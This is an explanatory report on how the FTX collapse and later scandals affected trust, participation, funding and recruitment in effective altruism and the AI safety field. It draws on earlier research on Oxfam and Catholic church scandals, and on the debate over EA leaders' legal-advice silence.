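# How scandals affected trust, participation and recruitment in effective altruism and AI safety

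## Effective altruism and AI safety before November 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. Supporters compare causes as well as charities, and they give mainly to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Many of them believe in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do today.

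Donors and recruits from effective altruism (EA) did much to build AI safety, the research and policy field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. On 11 November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of EA's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt, and other scandals followed. Whether these events led people in AI safety to distance themselves from the EA name depends partly on how closely the field and the movement were connected beforehand.

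### Donors and organisations

For most of the movement's history, one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, supplied most of its money. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Open Philanthropy, since renamed, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2020 the community was giving away roughly $420 million a year, about 60% of it through Open Philanthropy.

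That figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), which also put the wealth committed to EA causes at about $46 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of this and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion. The estimate was rough, and it came with a warning that FTX's value could easily fall by 80% in a crash. In 2021 the FTX founders had not yet given most of the money they had committed, and were donating only millions of dollars a year.

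The promise began to turn into grants in February 2022, when the FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and could spend up to $1 billion, according to the launch text reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022), which MacAskill co-wrote, reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund had put $34 million into effective altruism as an area of its own and $20 million into AI.

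Several meta organisations build or steer the EA community itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, online courses and the EA Forum, supports local and student groups, and employs a community health team that deals with harm between members. 80,000 Hours gives career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. It presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of one of its recommended careers, and later said it regretted doing so (80,000 Hours, 2023).

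CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were all projects of Effective Ventures, an umbrella of two legally separate charities, one British and one American. CEA explained in its review of 2022 that the British charity had itself been called CEA until recently. The trustees of the two charities were therefore responsible for organisations that most people knew by other names. 80,000 Hours left the group in April 2025.

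The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated from its 2019 survey of the movement that EA had about 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000. It counted people as active if they rated their engagement at least 3 on a five-point scale. 80,000 Hours applied the same method to the 2020 survey and estimated 7,400, but said there might have been no growth that year.

### How EA came to fund and staff AI safety

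Organised work on AI risk is older than EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. By 2005 its staff had turned to the danger that such a system might destroy humanity, and the institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival. The rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that met on the blog LessWrong, grew up around MIRI. EA took up AI risk in the early 2010s and, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, became a dominant influence on philanthropy in the field.

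Campos and Schiff date the shift to 2015 and 2016. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with advanced AI, and helped to found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy then opened an AI risk programme under Holden Karnofsky. The programme had granted $330 million by 2023, making Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker. Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were less pessimistic than MIRI. They expected AI to advance gradually, so that researchers could learn from experiments on real systems, which favoured work inside or close to the leading companies. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center.

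Effective altruism brought people as well as money into AI safety. 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk among its most pressing problems, and student groups and conferences introduced newcomers to people already in the field. CEA cited a software engineer who left a job to retrain in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, and who credited the decision to friends made at an EA conference.

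*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that overlapping communities interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It bases this claim on an analysis of web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Such practices can connect people who have no common membership or name, and by 2022 many AI safety institutions did not call themselves EA.

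### AI safety under its own name

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 70 organisations and research groups that do technical AI safety work. Of these, 39 started in 2022 or earlier, including 23 that started in 2021 or 2022. They include Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as university groups at Berkeley, MIT and New York University. The paper estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them technical. This is probably too low, since a researcher at one of the listed centres objected that the count covers only people at AI safety organisations and misses academics who do similar work under other labels.

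AI safety conferences and training programs also had their own names. The Future of Life Institute held meetings on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers, began in 2021, and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team began in 2022. In the summer of 2022, the ML Safety Scholars Program offered up to 100 students nine weeks of study in machine learning and safety. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the first Vitalik Buterin fellowships in "AI existential safety", named after the cryptocurrency founder who paid for them. They went to eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, chosen from almost 100 applicants.

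The AI safety field had also distanced itself from a movement before, without a scandal on the scale of FTX. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the years from 2013 as a separation from transhumanism, the movement for transcending human limits through technology. In that period, the Singularity Institute sold the "Singularity" brand and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

EA and AI safety shared major funders even where their names were separate. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley with no reference to EA in its title, had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The FTX Future Fund provided up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars and more than 20 small grants to university students for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. A student in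 mid-2022 could enter the field without joining an EA group, but there was a fair chance that an EA donor was funding the course.

### The engagement funnel and the boom of 2020 to 2022

Community builders picture recruitment as an engagement funnel that runs from first hearing of EA, through courses and events, to a pledge or a career change. CEA's *The funnel model* borrows the idea from sales, where many people visit a shop's website, fewer read about a product and fewer still buy it. The comparison helps staff see where they lose people, but CEA points out that community members affect one another's involvement, which customers usually do not. Agarwalla and Khandelwal (2021), in *The funnel or the individual*, add that the model is linear and defines engagement largely by what a person contributes to the movement.

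80,000 Hours noted that people often take several years to go from first hearing about EA to reporting high engagement in a survey. A fall in new interest in 2023 might therefore not reduce the number of committed members for some time.

*Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* showed that public interest in EA had been roughly flat from 2015. This was partly deliberate, because around 2017 organisations turned from reaching new people to helping those already interested find jobs. The growth of 2020 to 2022 was strongest in the middle of the recruitment funnel. CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023) gives the figures for groups, and *Good things that happened in EA this year* (2022) gives those for pledges.

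| Stage | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | Participants in CEA's online programmes | About 2,500 in 2022; cohort sizes roughly constant | CEA |
| Group | Known active EA groups | 233 in late 2020; 362 in January 2023 | CEA |
| Online discussion | Engagement with the EA Forum | 2.9 times as high in 2022 | CEA |
| Conference | Connections made between attendees | 5 times as many in 2022 as in 2021 | CEA |
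| Career advice | One-to-one calls | 3 times as many in 2022 as in 2020 | 80,000 Hours |
| Pledge | New Giving What We Can pledges | Over 1,400 in 2022; over 8,000 members in all | *Good things that happened in EA this year* |

Some of these increases overstate the movement's growth. Part of the rise in conference connections was probably a return to normal, because 2021 was a pandemic year. The number of student groups, which roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, is firmer evidence of growth. CEA attributed this growth mainly to its University Group Accelerator Program, which offers new organisers mentoring and stipends, and to more funding for community building. It expected fewer new groups in 2023 and gave the loss of funding after FTX as a main reason. That reason would have applied even if no student had thought worse of EA.

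Effective altruism then received a burst of publicity from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism, which appeared in the United States on 16 August 2022 and in Britain on 1 September. *Some updates in EA communications* had announced an extensive podcast tour to accompany it. By 23 September, *What We Owe The Future updated media list* (2022) had listed 21 podcast appearances, 32 articles and 8 other items. In *EA Publicity Drive*, slg (2022) observed a jump in searches for "longtermism". Monthly views of the EffectiveAltruism.org home page reached about 50,000 in October, after staying between 10,000 and 20,000 for most of the previous five years.

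Other things raised the numbers in the same year. A new full-time outreach worker started at 80,000 Hours in January 2022, and by May the organisation was on course to quadruple its yearly growth in subscribers. FTX money also raised the baseline directly. The Future Fund's regranting programme, which let outside people recommend grants, put $100,000 into prizes for essays criticising EA, and CEA noticed that many spikes in Forum traffic came around the time of such contests.

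A comparison of early 2023 with autumn 2022 therefore starts from a peak. Some of the later fall in participation would have happened anyway once the reviews and podcasts about the book stopped, and some was due to the loss of a large donor. Using early 2022 as the baseline removes the book's effect, but the donor's money still affects the comparison.

### The scandals of 2022 and 2023

Six episodes strained effective altruism (EA) within about a year. The ones involving Bostrom, Nonlinear and OpenAI were at least as much a part of AI safety as of EA, so AI safety had its own problems in addition to those of its donors.

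- 11 November 2022, FTX: the exchange filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund closed. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.
- December 2022, Wytham Abbey: critics inside and outside EA took up Effective Ventures' purchase, earlier that year, of a manor house near Oxford as a conference venue. The price was about £15 million.
- January 2023, the Bostrom email: Nick Bostrom published an apology for an email from 1996 that contained a racial slur and a claim about race and intelligence.
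- February 2023, the sexual misconduct reports: *Time* magazine published accounts by women who reported harassment or abuse by men connected with EA. Later that month a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity resigned over his own conduct.
- September 2023, the Nonlinear dispute: a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum set out complaints by two former workers about their pay and treatment at Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation. Its founders disputed the account.
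- 17 November 2023, the OpenAI board crisis: the company's board, some of whose members had ties to EA, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back in the post within a week.

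## What earlier scandals in charities, churches and industries had shown

Very few people in effective altruism or AI safety took part in the wrongdoing behind these episodes, but the rest still risked losing money and standing. Sociologists, economists and management researchers had studied such losses in other settings long before 2022, and their findings suggest what to look for in EA.

### How a scandal harms people who did nothing wrong

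In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman observed that people think less of a convict's daughter, or of someone married to a psychiatric patient, just because of the relationship. He called this "courtesy stigma" and added that it gives others a reason to avoid or end such relationships. The wider term is stigma by association, which means losing standing because of a tie to a wrongdoer rather than one's own conduct. Organisations that had taken FTX money faced this risk immediately. Within a week of the bankruptcy, Stanford University had taken down its announcement of a $1.5 million Future Fund grant, as Cheney reported in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* (2022).

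A scandal at one organisation can also damage others that outsiders place in the same category, even if they have no direct tie to it, an effect known as scandal spillover. *Undeserved Loss* (2009), by Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve, found that after a scandal at the Swedish insurer Skandia, savers also withdrew money from the mutual funds of companies that had done nothing wrong, and companies that resembled Skandia suffered more. *Managing an Industrial Stigma Spillover* (Zhang, 2021) describes the same process across a whole industry, where innocent firms lose business because they are in the same trade as the offender. An EA charity that had received no money from Bankman-Fried could lose supporters in this way.

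A betrayal may reduce trust in others who share only a group label with the betrayer. *Once bitten, twice shy* reports six studies in which people saw one party betray another's trust and then decided whether to trust someone new. They trusted the newcomer less if the newcomer belonged, at least in name, to the betrayer's group, but the distrust did not spread beyond that group. The effect appeared in economic games and in real donations to charities, and it came from the feeling that the betrayer had broken an expectation.

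Prominence and visible ties add to the damage. The marketing researchers Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found in 2006 that a scandal spreads more easily when people see the offending brand as typical of its category. Bankman-Fried was far richer than other effective altruists, but he seemed typical to newspaper readers who had heard of no one else in the movement. Miller, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that when one company in a formal partnership broke the law, its partner's shares did worse.

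People also seem to hold charities to a stricter standard, punishing a nonprofit more harshly than a company for the same offence. Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues (2022) call this the "moral disillusionment effect" in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations*. The finding is about offenders, not bystanders, and FTX was a company. But its founder had said he was making money in order to give it away, so many people may have judged him, and the movement he gave to, by the standard they apply to charities.

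An innocent organisation can try to protect itself by stressing how it differs from the offender or by dropping the shared name. *Once bitten, twice shy* suggests that distrust follows the label. If so, a new name could work well against spillover, but it would help less against stigma by association, because past grants and friendships remain on record. Roehm and Tybout found that a public denial helps a competitor that customers already suspect, but backfires when customers had not made the connection. An AI safety group that few people linked to EA might therefore have done best not to comment.

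### Oxfam and other aid charities in 2018

In February 2018 newspapers reported that Oxfam staff had used prostitutes in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* describes how the scandal quickly spread to other aid organisations. Some of the damage was spillover from Oxfam, but journalists and regulators also found misconduct at some of the other charities that suffered.

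Public opinion moved less than many had feared. Sight Magazine reported that in a poll of 1,000 people in Britain by the consultancy nfpSynergy, the share with confidence in charities fell from 60% to 54%. The share with confidence in aid and development agencies fell from 40% to 36%, a change close to what chance alone can produce in a sample of that size. nfpSynergy concluded that other kinds of charity had escaped harm because the public already saw overseas aid as separate.

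The effect was weaker still in Australia, where no local charity was involved. Wood (2018), in *Has the Haiti scandal caused a collapse in trust in Australian NGOs?*, compared a survey of over 1,000 people from late 2017 with one of 500 people in March 2018. Average trust in Australian aid charities had fallen by a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant. In case people had not connected Oxfam with aid charities in general, Wood asked another 500 people a version of the question that named Oxfam. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the first 500. They did differ from the 2017 answers, but Wood was unsure how to interpret this because the wording had changed.

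Oxfam's supporters reacted more strongly and for longer than the charity expected. About 7,000 regular givers in Britain cancelled within weeks. *What Oxfam cancellations tell us about donor motivation* (2018) puts this at 3.5% of British income and notes that regular donations continue unless the donor cancels them. In March Oxfam assumed that the departures were over. By July it had lost as many regular givers in six months as it normally lost in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Civil Society later reported that income from regular giving fell by a tenth, from £52.2 million to £47 million, and then to £44.3 million the year after. Yet the research firm Savanta, which tracks opinion of British charities daily, found that public trust in Oxfam had started to recover within weeks of the first reports.

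Oxfam said it could not tell how much of the lost income was due to the scandal, because regular giving varies from year to year. Its later accounts also mention that young people find regular giving less appealing. The effect on British giving as a whole is also uncertain. The Week reported in *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* that fewer people gave to charity in 2018, which the sector's umbrella body blamed on new fundraising and data protection rules, but that the total given hardly changed.

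People's answers to pollsters were also a poor guide to what they did. Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel ‘negatively’ about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal* reported a survey in which more than a third of respondents said they were less inclined to give to any charity, but no drop in giving on that scale followed. Effective altruists who told a survey that they had lost trust may likewise not have acted on it.

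Large funders behaved differently from individual donors. Many institutions froze their funding for Oxfam, and most resumed it after their own audits, according to Civil Society's *Oxfam records record 427m income despite fundraising slump after Haiti scandal*. While the charity regulator was investigating Save the Children UK, the charity temporarily stopped bidding for British government money, and it received £17 million less from that source in 2019. Save the Children (2020) reported that total income still rose by £4 million to £307 million because the United Nations and others gave more.

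### Catholic parishes in the United States

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from the American Catholic Church, because its abuse scandals broke in thousands of places at different times. In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) recorded 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010, dating each by the first news article about it. They compared zip codes before and after a scandal with zip codes that had none at the time. The two groups had followed the same trend before the articles appeared, which is good reason to think the scandals caused the later difference.

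| Outcome | Effect of one scandal after four years or more |
|---|---|
| Employees of religious organisations in the zip code | Down 3%, equivalent to about 9% among Catholics |
| Going to church more than once a month, among people raised Catholic | Down 12.2 percentage points |
| Belief in God, same group | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Belief in an afterlife, same group | Up 1.2 points, not significant |
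| Charitable giving that taxpayers itemised | Down 1.3% |

Church attendance fell, but belief in God fell by less, if at all. The survey was too small to rule out a slight loss of belief.

The losses also developed slowly. Many Catholics tried other churches for the first three years and only later gave up religious affiliation. More than ten years after a scandal, neither participation nor giving had fully recovered. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate that charities lost about $2.4 billion a year in donations, while the Church's lawsuits and other direct costs had totaled about $3 billion over four decades. Since beliefs had barely changed, they think people gave less because they no longer met fellow churchgoers who asked them to give and expected them to.

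The fall in religious employment and in the number of Catholic schools was less than half as large in neighbouring zip codes as in the scandal's own, and close to zero farther away. Parishes also suffered if the accused priest worked there when the news broke but had allegedly committed the abuse elsewhere. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no significant difference between these parishes and those where the abuse was said to have happened. This is close to Goffman's courtesy stigma, although some of these parishes also lost their priest, which may explain part of the harm.

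*Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman, 2011) examined whether the Catholic Church's scandal hurt other churches too or led people to join them, using almost 22,000 survey responses from 1993 to 2006 and a count of new allegations in each state. Ten more allegations lowered the share of people who called themselves Catholic by about half a percentage point. Nationally this came to 2 million people, or 3% of Catholics. Other churches gained members and, by a rough estimate, at least $3 billion in donations over about five years. Hungerman found no significant sign that the scandal had put people off religion in general, at least at first.

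Surprisingly, former Catholics were about four times as likely to become Baptists as Episcopalians, although Episcopalian worship is much closer to what they had known. In a follow-up survey of 699 former Catholics, only about a quarter, roughly 180 people, gave the scandal as an important reason for leaving, and the pattern among them was similar. The most common answer across the survey was that people had gradually drifted away.

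These results seem to conflict with the Swedish case, in which companies similar to the offender lost customers. The difference is probably due to how broadly people assigned blame. Swedish savers saw Skandia as one fund company among others, while Americans saw the abuse as a Catholic problem. For AI safety, much depended on whether people saw it as part of EA or as a separate field that shared some donors.

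### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of an organisation in decline can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to speak up. Leaving is easier when members have a good alternative. Hirschman warned that the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the people best able to reform it.

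Loyalty helps to explain why donors and volunteers may react differently. Jedicke, Nolte and Lindenmeier (2026), in *Volunteer Responses to Scandals in Nonprofit Organizations*, showed 415 German volunteers fictional cases in which a charity's board had mismanaged funds. The volunteers became less willing to give money and, to a smaller extent, less willing to give time. A plausible explanation is that volunteering is part of a person's social life and identity, whereas a donor can cancel a payment without anyone noticing. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and the Oxfam case gives reason to doubt that such answers predict behaviour.

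Jedicke and colleagues also considered three ways volunteers reason about a scandal. Some excuse the behaviour (moral rationalisation), some condemn it but judge the charity's work separately (moral decoupling), and some count it against everything the charity does (moral coupling). Volunteers who saw the scandal as serious and could not resolve their discomfort tended to blame the whole organisation and were more likely to stop volunteering. An effective altruist could quite easily decouple by condemning Bankman-Fried's crimes while still believing that malaria nets save lives.

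Members of EA could also leave partially. A researcher could stop going to EA conferences and calling themselves an EA, but keep the same job and funder. This was easier in AI safety, which already had its own courses and employers. Hirschman pointed out that people may still care about an organisation after leaving it if its actions continue to affect them. Someone who left EA but worked on AI risk still had a stake in how EA donors spent their money.

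People who post angrily on the EA Forum or give low ratings in a survey of members still care enough to complain, though their complaints are easy to mistake for signs of decline. Most people who have left for good say nothing, and surveys of members miss them.

### How a movement differs from a charity

Oxfam had a board, a regulator and a chief executive who could apologise for the whole organisation, and its funders could audit it before deciding whether to resume their grants. EA has no central body with that authority. Effective Ventures could investigate its own charities, but no one could expel a person from effective altruism, and an apology from one leader did not bind anyone else.

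The lack of a centre also lets an EA-inspired research group drop the name quickly, which would be much harder for a Catholic parish. If the most respected groups drop it, those that keep the name have to defend it without their help.

Departures from EA are hard to count because it has no membership roll and people can drift away without cancelling anything. Hungerman faced a milder version of this problem, because the Church's records often still listed people who had left. EA also got most of its money from one grantmaker, which could change course with a single decision, whereas thousands of Oxfam donors kept giving because they took no action.

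Finally, the FTX collapse affected the whole movement on the same day and removed a major source of its funding. Bottan and Perez-Truglia could compare places with and without a scandal, but EA has no unaffected part to use as a comparison. That makes it much harder to separate the effects of lost reputation from those of lost money.

### Predictions for effective altruism

At the time, Charlie Bresler, who co-founded the charity adviser The Life You Can Save, told Cheney that the EA brand might suffer in the short term but that causes such as global poverty would not. Tim Ogden, who chaired the board of GiveWell, agreed that no one would turn against bed nets because of FTX, but he worried about pandemic preparedness, since people might connect FTX with longtermism and longtermism with work on pandemics. AI safety faced the same danger because it was at least as closely associated with longtermism.

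The earlier cases support some more detailed predictions, which the evidence from EA can test:

1. Insiders react more than the general public. The Catholic losses were local, and Australians hardly changed their minds about aid charities. Trust should therefore fall further among EA members than among people who barely know the movement.
2. Belief outlasts affiliation. Members should continue to accept the main ideas of EA while they attend fewer events or stop using the name. They may still give less if they no longer meet other people who give.
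3. Participation recovers more slowly than opinion. Oxfam was still losing donors after public trust had begun to rise. A drop in EA activity that ended within a few months would look more like the end of the publicity for MacAskill's book.
4. Organisations and people with the most to lose from the tie distance themselves first, especially if they have another name to use. AI safety groups that need the trust of governments or companies should move earlier than groups whose purpose is to promote EA.
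5. Most people who leave give other reasons, or several reasons at once. Only a quarter of the former Catholics cited the abuse scandal, although it had been in the news for years.

It is less clear whether to expect people in EA to withdraw their money or their time first. The German volunteers were quicker to withdraw their money than their time, but among American Catholics participation seems to have fallen more than giving. The funding lost when FTX collapsed is not evidence either way, because no donor chose to withdraw it.

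The effect on AI safety is the hardest to predict. If the stigma spread from EA, the field should have lost recruits and funders too. If people treated AI safety as a substitute, as some Catholics treated the Baptist church, it should have gained the people EA lost. It could also have grown for reasons unrelated to the scandal, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. A rise in newcomers to AI safety would fit either of the last two explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing where the newcomers came from, and whether organisations had begun to drop the EA name before November 2022.

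## Leaders' silence on legal advice, November 2022 to 2024

Prominent effective altruists condemned the fraud at FTX within days. Most of those who had worked closely with Bankman-Fried then said little about it in public for more than a year, mainly citing legal advice. Members could therefore react to their leaders' reluctance to discuss the fraud as well as to the fraud itself.

### From condemnation to silence

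The Future Fund's staff announced their departure in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) on the evening before FTX filed for bankruptcy. MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund, also resigned. He posted a Twitter thread on 11 November and republished it on the EA Forum the next day as *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He wrote that if FTX's leaders had misused customers' money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and that he hoped to write more soon.

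Readers commenting on MacAskill's statement also asked what checks he had made before joining the fund, and whether he had known about a 2018 dispute at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Others asked why he had put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk about buying Twitter. Seventeen months later, MacAskill gave his account of the Alameda dispute and the Musk introduction.

On 15 November Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, told Forum readers to expect less from EA organisations than they would like. He explained that legal proceedings could be very long and that staff were short of facts and time. Two days later his colleague Julia Wise warned in *Media attention on EA (again)* (2022) that any public comment about FTX could have legal implications.

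Legal advice was only one reason for waiting. In *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky (2022) said he would still share anything urgent but did not want to rush his reflections on what had gone wrong, because he expected a later discussion to be better.

Leaders were silent about some fairly routine matters. On 30 November CNBC reported that CEA had filed a "serious incident report" about FTX with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. In *CEA serious incident report*, a Forum user who had seen no explanation from CEA asked what this meant for donors.

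### The restrictions at Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures had the tightest limits, which covered CEA, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, described them in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for anything they said publicly about FTX. The charities loosened the rule slightly in late December and much further in February 2023. After that, people needed approval only to discuss Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX, though many members most wanted to hear about that relationship.

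MacAskill was a trustee of the British charity and had his own lawyers. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalled drafting a blog post and replies to Forum comments soon after the collapse. His lawyers strongly opposed publication. Advisers told him matters would be clearer by January, then kept moving the date. By March 2023 he felt ready to speak and had a post ready.

By then Effective Ventures had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its ties to FTX, and Mintz objected to MacAskill's draft. As MacAskill remembered it, the firm said the draft came close to making it consider dropping the investigation, because it feared that a public statement would influence what other witnesses told it. Effective Ventures generally followed Mintz's view but could not share its own legal advice with MacAskill, so he found it hard to judge the pros and cons.

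Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Robinson announced the result that December. Robinson's *EV updates* also reported a $26.8 million settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate. MacAskill then planned to record podcasts in February 2024, but one host's schedule delayed them by a month. His long interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), appeared on 16 April, and his written reflections followed two days later. Legal advice and the investigation account for roughly the first 13 of the 17 months of silence, and travel and scheduling account for most of the rest.

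Other leaders spoke sooner. *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* collects reflections that he posted after a few months. Toby Ord and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published theirs in 2023. Because 80,000 Hours was part of Effective Ventures, Todd's post shows that Effective Ventures' rules did not prevent every kind of reflection.

### Why lawyers advise silence

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Tyler Whitmer (2022) set out the reasoning in *The relative silence on FTX/SBF is likely the result of sound legal advice*. Until recently he had been a partner at a large law firm, where he had worked on cases arising from the failures of Enron and Lehman Brothers. He had no inside knowledge of FTX and had just lost a promised grant from the Future Fund.

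Lawyers in a large bankruptcy can use discovery, in which a court compels people to hand over relevant emails, messages and testimony. Even a blameless witness may need to pay a lawyer for many hours of preparation. A public statement can draw the other side's attention to someone they would otherwise have ignored, and a hostile lawyer can exploit any mistake in it. Whitmer had found that even very capable clients struggled to separate what they knew at the time from what they later read in the press. Someone who confuses the two can appear to have known about a fraud months before they did.

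A lawyer posting as Jason explained a further problem for organisations in reply to Whitmer. A corporation's knowledge consists only of what its people know, so if its chief executive writes about having known something, a court will probably attribute that knowledge to the organisation, and opponents can use the statement as an admission.

A bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments that the failed company made to others, so Effective Ventures, which had taken grants from FTX, had money at stake. Robinson disclosed that some of its projects had spent money that FTX had promised but never paid. In the early months the charities struggled to work out how much FTX money they held, so a confident public answer could easily have been wrong.

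Trustees must also act in the interests of their own charity, which can differ from those of a wider movement. Effective Ventures housed organisations with little interest in discussing FTX, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. If MacAskill or CEA had said something that led to a lawsuit, all the projects would have shared the cost. Robinson gives this as a major reason for the caution, and it was also one reason the boards later decided to make every project independent. Some AI organisations therefore left an EA umbrella at least partly to avoid shared legal risk, whatever they thought of the EA name.

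Legal privilege made it difficult even to explain the rules. Privilege lets a client keep discussions with a lawyer from an opponent, but the client can lose it by telling others what the lawyer said. Effective Ventures also had to follow both British and American law, and British law protects less of this material. Managers worried that a frank message to staff might later reach the estate's lawyers.

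### What silence costs a movement without a centre

Most charities that face a scandal answer to a range of donors, who can privately demand an explanation and stop giving if they don't get one. In the comments on MacAskill's reflections, Jason pointed out that Effective Ventures answered mainly to Open Philanthropy, which was itself an insider. EA community members, many of whom had accepted lower salaries to work on EA causes, were the closest equivalent to worried donors. They had no private meeting where they could ask questions, so they had to ask them on a public forum.

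EA also asks its members to settle disagreements by open argument. When the people who know most stop taking part, others have to rely on rumour, and they may take silence as evidence of guilt. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, argued in November 2022 that people needed information quickly because many were deciding what to do about lost grants. He also wanted leaders to put their views on record before hindsight changed them. He expected years of guarded conversation to cause more distress than the court cases would.

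Robinson largely accepts this account of the costs. He believes the policy made it much harder for the community to understand what had happened, hurt many people connected with Effective Ventures and contributed to a loss of trust in prominent figures and institutions. But he is still very unsure whether the policy was a mistake.

### The argument over the advice

*The cost of speaking.* Habryka replied to Whitmer that the warning about legal costs came without any estimate of their size. He supplied one, guessing that a leader who wrote publicly had at most a 10% chance of serious involvement in the proceedings, and that involvement would cost about $10,000 and 25 hours:

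0.1 × ($10,000 + 25 hours) = $1,000 + 2.5 hours

He thought most EA leaders would gladly pay that to speak freely. He also paid a researcher to look at earlier cases. In the main Enron trial, the witnesses were experts, investigators, character witnesses or people who had worked for Enron or its auditor. None resembled a charity that had received the money innocently.

Jason objected to looking at criminal trials, because most of the burden falls on people in civil cases that never reach trial. The trustee recovering money for the victims of Bernard Madoff's fraud had filed about 1,000 lawsuits, and the trustee's law firm had charged $1.4 billion. Jason guessed that speaking out would add about $250,000 to a medium or large EA organisation's expected costs from lawsuits. An internal investigation to check the statement's accuracy might cost another $25,000 to $250,000. He had little confidence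 in these estimates.

Jason's first figure is 250 times Habryka's, but Jason had in mind an organisation that might become a defendant, while Habryka had in mind an individual who might become a witness. Both figures could be roughly right. If so, someone with no FTX money and no formal role could have spoken at little cost, but a trustee of Effective Ventures could not.

*The value of more information.* Whitmer believed that public recollections would confuse the record, harm innocent people mentioned in them and waste money that should go to FTX's creditors. Court testimony is more reliable because witnesses prepare and speak under oath. Habryka thought that accurate information usually helps people reach accurate conclusions, and he was willing to bet that the creditors would want leaders to speak. Whitmer offered to take the other side but doubted that anyone could design a bet to settle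 the question. Whitmer is probably right about hurried accounts of who said what in 2018, which could easily mislead, and Habryka is probably right about a plain description of Effective Ventures' structure, which could do little harm if someone had checked it.

Whitmer told readers that the courts would reveal the story in time. In the same discussion, one commenter asked why leaders should keep quiet for perhaps five to seven years if discovery would expose their old messages anyway. The commenter also cited Peter Hartree's suggestion that over 90% of the legal risk might predate the collapse. Jason answered that discovery usually takes place under an order that keeps documents confidential, and that most such cases settle, which weakens both positions. The courts convicted Bankman-Fried, but Effective Ventures settled, so members could not count on litigation for a full account of its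 dealings with him.

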